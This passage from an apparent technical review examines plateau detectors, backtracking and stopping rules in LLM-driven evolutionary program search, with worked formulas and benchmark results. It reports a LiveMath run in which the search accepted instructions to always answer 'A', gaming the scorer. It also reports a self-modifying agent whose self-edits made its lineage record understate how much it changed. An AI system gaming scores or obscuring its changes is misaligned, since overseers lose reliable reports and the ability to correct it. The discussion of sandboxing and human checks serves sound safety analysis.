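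All four groups that ran such searches kept the agents in isolated environments. DGM also has time limits and an archive that lets people trace every change back through an agent's ancestors. Liu and colleagues call for a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent access to real systems, because a harmful edit can persist in later versions. Weng and colleagues add that the accumulated changes may become too complex for people to understand fully.

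The family tree can also understate how much an agent has changed between tests. Wang and colleagues found an agent that had rewritten its procedure so that each instruction triggered several rounds of changes to itself, which the tree records as a single step.

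## Plateau detectors and stopping rules

Some search systems detect plateaus automatically and change how they search, and one statistical rule stops the search entirely. Detecting a plateau requires only the scores so far, so it is much easier than forecasting when the plateau will end. The available detectors can detect that progress has stopped, but they can't distinguish a plateau that will last from one that is about to end in a jump.

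### Going back to an earlier state

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to recover the equation of an oscillating system from data. Runs that didn't find a good solution in the first few iterations rarely found one later. The researchers suspect this happens because the prompt fills up with summaries of failed attempts, which lead the model to propose similar ideas.

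PACEvolve measures progress as the share of the remaining gap that each generation closes, and then takes a moving average:

R_t = (s_{t−1} − s_t) / (s_{t−1} − r)

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) R_t

- s_t is the best score after generation t, where lower is better.
- r is the target, such as an error of zero.
- R_t is the share of the gap closed, or 0 if the best score did not improve.
- m_t is the moving average, which the researchers call momentum.
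- β sets how slowly old progress fades from the average.

A fall in error from 10 to 8 counts the same as a fall from 1 to 0.8, because both close 20% of the gap to zero. When m_t drops below a preset threshold, the system intervenes.

During a plateau R_t is zero, so the momentum shrinks by the same factor, β, every generation. If β is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.01, a run with a momentum of 0.05 triggers an intervention after 16 generations without improvement, and a run with a momentum of 0.2 does so after 29. The signal is in effect a timer that restarts at each improvement and runs longer after large ones, and nothing about the programs in the archive affects it.

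The signal also needs a sensible target, which is hard to choose for an open problem. If the lowest possible value is 1.50 but the user sets the target to 0, an improvement from 1.52 to 1.51 counts as closing 0.7% of the gap instead of half.

Once triggered, an island either goes back to one of its own earlier states or combines its work with that of another island. Going back removes everything since that state from the prompt, and early states are more likely choices than recent ones. The system picks between the two actions at random, with probabilities that depend on how much of its original gap each island has closed. With two islands, the published formula gives these probabilities:

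| Gap closed by the stuck island | Gap closed by the other island | Chance of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% |
| 80% | 30% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% |

Yan and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by adding them one at a time and running each version ten times for 1,000 iterations on the oscillator task. A structured memory, which groups experiments by idea and drops unpromising ideas, improved the average and best results but left some runs stuck. Adding backtracking eliminated the worst results but made the best ones slightly worse, because it left less of the budget for refining good solutions. Combining work across islands raised the average again.

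This is reasonable evidence that backtracking rescues some runs on this task. It doesn't show that the momentum signal triggers it at the right moment, because backtracking at random times might have worked as well. Like the restarts in X-evolve, backtracking may help simply by giving each run more attempts.

The oscillator task also has a smooth score, which rewards partial progress. Yan and colleagues warn that when rewards are sparse, a model can't build on its history and the search becomes exhaustive. They list the cap set problem among the tasks without a smooth score, so the ablation provides little evidence about jumps on such tasks.

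PACEvolve also cut the time to train a small language model from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds, in four steps. The first step spread the training data across the chips and loaded it in advance, and later ones changed the model's starting values and settings. The researchers describe the code changes in each step, but not whether the system had just backtracked.

### Moving away from shared ideas

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the sequential sampling method that Gideoni and colleagues used as a baseline. It adds a list of ideas, properties that programs with quite different code can share, such as using a linear program to set the radii in circle packing. A language model finds candidate ideas by comparing programs whose scores the current list doesn't explain, and another call labels each program with the ideas it uses. For some later programs, ExpEvolve prompts the model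 to add or remove a particular idea.

The system declares a plateau after 40 programs without an improvement in the best score, which is four generations of 10 or two generations of 20, depending on the configuration. Changes of less than 0.01% don't count. In circle packing, the step from AlphaEvolve's record to ShinkaEvolve's would be too small to count.

Searches often go 40 programs without improvement. If scores were draws from a fixed distribution, a run that had already produced 100 programs would have a 71% chance of finding no new best in the next 40. A plateau detector that triggers after 40 programs without improvement will therefore often do so in searches that are no more stuck than before.

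When ExpEvolve reaches a plateau, a language model reads the eight best programs and names properties they share. A second model judges which ideas make sense only in combination with these properties. ExpEvolve then stops recommending those ideas or requests programs without them. It also tells the proposer that the current combination has stalled and devotes more proposals to random exploration. Normal search resumes as soon as the best score improves.

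A theorem in the paper explains why the search should try new combinations of ideas. Suppose every program so far has either both of two ideas or neither. If only one of the ideas affects the score, the results can't show which one. Suppose also that the best possible program depends on which idea matters, and that any other program scores at least Δ lower. A search that never tries one idea without the other will make the same final choice in both cases, so in at least one of them it loses at least Δ/2 on average, however long it runs.

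The theorem also limits forecasting. The archive would be identical in both cases, even if separating the ideas would produce a jump in one and no change in the other. No statistic of that archive could therefore distinguish the two cases, although knowledge about the problem from other sources might.

Chen and colleagues tested ExpEvolve on 11 mathematical tasks, with 200 programs per run and three runs per setting. Its average final score was usually better than that of plain sequential sampling or ShinkaEvolve. On a task about matrices with large determinants, for example, it averaged 0.921 in the 20-generation configuration, compared with 0.664 for sequential sampling. The 200-program budget excludes the extra model calls that find, label and judge ideas, so the advantage at equal tokens would be smaller.

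These comparisons evaluate the whole system, but the timing of the gains limits how much the plateau response can have contributed. On four tasks in two configurations, ExpEvolve needed 1.7 to 26.2 times fewer programs to reach the final average score of sequential sampling.

The three largest ratios come from scores that ExpEvolve reached within its first 5, 10 and 13 programs. It looks for ideas only once it has 15 working programs, so ideas can't explain these ratios. The plateau response can't begin before 50 programs in one configuration and 60 in the other, so it could have contributed only to the three smallest of the eight ratios, which lie between 1.7 and 2.2.

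In one published run, six of the 11 new best programs came from prompts that recommended an idea, and such prompts produced 92 of the 200 proposals. If all proposals had been equally likely to succeed, six or more of the 11 would have come from these prompts about 39% of the time. This comparison is slightly biased against these prompts, because the ideas weren't available at the start, when improvements are most frequent.

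### Did the response end the plateau?

An improvement shortly after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention worked, because plateaus also end by chance. A system that intervenes on every plateau will therefore appear to end many of them. Chen and colleagues show two trajectories from machine-learning tasks in which progress followed guided search or exploration after a stall, but such examples can't show whether progress would have resumed without the intervention.

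In a better test, the system would choose at random whether to respond each time the detector signaled a plateau, and researchers could compare the next 50 proposals in the two groups. This would measure the effect of the response. To test the detector, they would also need to try the same response at times when it had not signaled a plateau. The PACEvolve ablation comes closest to this test, but it only compares whole runs with and without backtracking, on one task.

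The comparison by Oved and colleagues, discussed earlier, included two other adaptive systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX. AdaEvolve shifts effort according to recent gains, much as the bandit allocator BaSE does between parallel runs, and EvoX rewrites its own search strategy. With GPT-5 mini and the same number of tokens, both reached best scores similar to OpenEvolve's, though adapting might still have helped in particular runs.

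### Stopping when gains become too small

Yin and colleagues' stopping rule compares the results of the current version (the incumbent) and a proposed replacement (the candidate) on the same validation tasks in each round. Each task gets a value X of +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if their results match.

The best score alone can't show whether proposals are getting worse, because it stays flat whether a rejected candidate almost matched the incumbent or failed badly. The rule uses both kinds of rejection. It keeps an evidence score W, which starts at 1 and changes every round:

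W_t = W_{t−1} × Π_i [1 + λ(ε − X_{t,i})]

- X_{t,i} is the value for task i in round t, and Π_i multiplies the factors for all tasks.
- ε is the smallest average gain worth another round, set to 0.01, or one percentage point, in the main experiments.
- λ controls how strongly each result counts. The main experiments choose it from earlier rounds, up to a maximum of 0.5.

The table shows the effect of one round with 200 validation tasks and λ = 0.5.

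| Candidate's results compared with the incumbent's | Evidence score is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Ten more tasks solved | 0.003 |
| Two more tasks solved | 0.68 |
| No difference on any task | 2.71 |
| Two fewer tasks solved | 6.08 |

The system raises an alarm when the evidence score reaches 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Three rounds without any difference bring the score to 19.9, so the alarm comes in the fourth.

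A single evidence score would react slowly after early success. If the first candidate solved ten more tasks, the score would need nine rounds with no difference to recover and reach 20. The rule therefore starts a new evidence score every round and uses the highest. The round in which that score started is the rule's estimate of when useful progress ended, and the system returns the version it had just before that round.

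If every candidate has an expected gain of at least ε, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds, or 20 rounds for δ = 0.05. This guarantee is modest for a search with a 40-round budget, and a single run can stop much earlier than the average. The proof also assumes that the results on different tasks are independent once the candidate is fixed.

The main tests used a system called SkillOpt, which improves written instructions, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

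| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Alarm | Tokens saved | Test accuracy with early stop | Test accuracy of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 200 | Round 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 200 | Round 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 24 | Round 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

The accuracy differences are small, but the 95% confidence interval for OfficeQA runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 6.4. With only 24 validation tasks, the alarm would take 26 rounds to trigger if candidates matched the incumbent on every task. It triggered in round 8, so some candidates had failed tasks the incumbent could solve.

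The alarm came later when progress was slower. On SearchQA, it came in round 12 with Qwen3-32B and in round 4 with DeepSeek. There was no alarm on SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds and was still improving in round 11.

### When a jump comes after the alarm

Stopping early also avoided a bad result on a benchmark called LiveMath. The alarm came in round 8, and the rule returned the version from round 1. In the full run, the system accepted instructions in round 16 that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. Validation accuracy rose sharply because "A" was too often the correct answer. Yin and colleagues point out that their rule stopped the search because useful gains had ended, not because it detected this scorer exploit.

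The same run also contradicts the rule's key assumption, that low improvement persists once it begins. The measured score jumped in round 16, eight rounds after the alarm. Stopping was the right decision because the jump was an exploit, but the rule would also have stopped in round 8 if the jump had been a real breakthrough.

The rule is most likely to miss rare, large jumps, because they add little to the expected gain per round. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 200 chance of raising accuracy by 40 percentage points and otherwise changes nothing. The average gain is 0.2 points per round, below the one-point threshold. With 200 validation tasks and λ = 0.5, the alarm comes in round 4 unless a jump happens first, which has a 2% chance. A search of 200 rounds would have a 63% chance of finding the jump. The alarm therefore doesn't rule out further large gains, and whether a longer search is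 worthwhile depends on what each round costs and how much a 40-point gain is worth.

Lowering ε to 0.1 points, below the average gain, only delays the alarm until round 30, by which time 14% of runs would have jumped. The guarantee against false alarms does not apply here because it requires each candidate, once written, to have a sufficient expected gain. In this example, almost every candidate has no expected gain once written, even though the search as a whole is worthwhile.

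The assumption fails more often on some tasks than on others. On the engineering tasks in *Frontier-Eng*, most of the gain came early, so stopping after an early plateau would usually have sacrificed little improvement. In the slowest circle-packing run, a plateau of 110 calls preceded the decisive jump. The stopping rule can't be applied directly to circle packing, because it needs many tasks with right or wrong answers and a packing has a single score. But any rule that stops after a few dozen calls without progress would have ended that run before the jump.

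Finding new best programs isn't enough reason to continue a search, either. In the EVIL study, a run of 800 iterations produced 21 new best programs but no noticeable gain on test data. A plateau detector that tracked only the best score would have reset 21 times. Drawing 800 programs from a fixed distribution would have produced about seven new bests, so the search was probably still improving on the data used for scoring.

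### Checking a run at intervals

The difference between detecting a plateau and forecasting its end matters to anyone who checks a search only occasionally. Suppose the hazard of a jump is a constant 2% per generation. The chance of at least one jump in k generations is then 1 − 0.98^k.

| Generations between checks | Chance of at least one jump in between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
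| 25 | 40% |
| 50 | 64% |

With a check every 25 generations, there is about a 40% chance of at least one jump between checks and a 9% chance of two or more. When there is a jump, the first one goes unnoticed for about 13 generations on average. Keeping the chance of a jump between checks below 5% would require checking every two generations.

If the hazard is constant, a plateau alarm doesn't change these figures. If the operator takes the alarm as a sign that little will happen and checks every 50 generations instead of every 25, the chance of an unseen jump rises from 40% to 64%. Longer intervals would make sense only if a forecast that had passed the tests described earlier showed that the hazard had fallen.

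The evaluator already scores every program, so the system could instead pause and notify someone whenever the best score rises by more than a set amount. This removes most of the delay without a forecast. It can't catch a change that the score doesn't measure, and someone still has to inspect the program, because a scorer exploit would set off the same alert as a real improvement.
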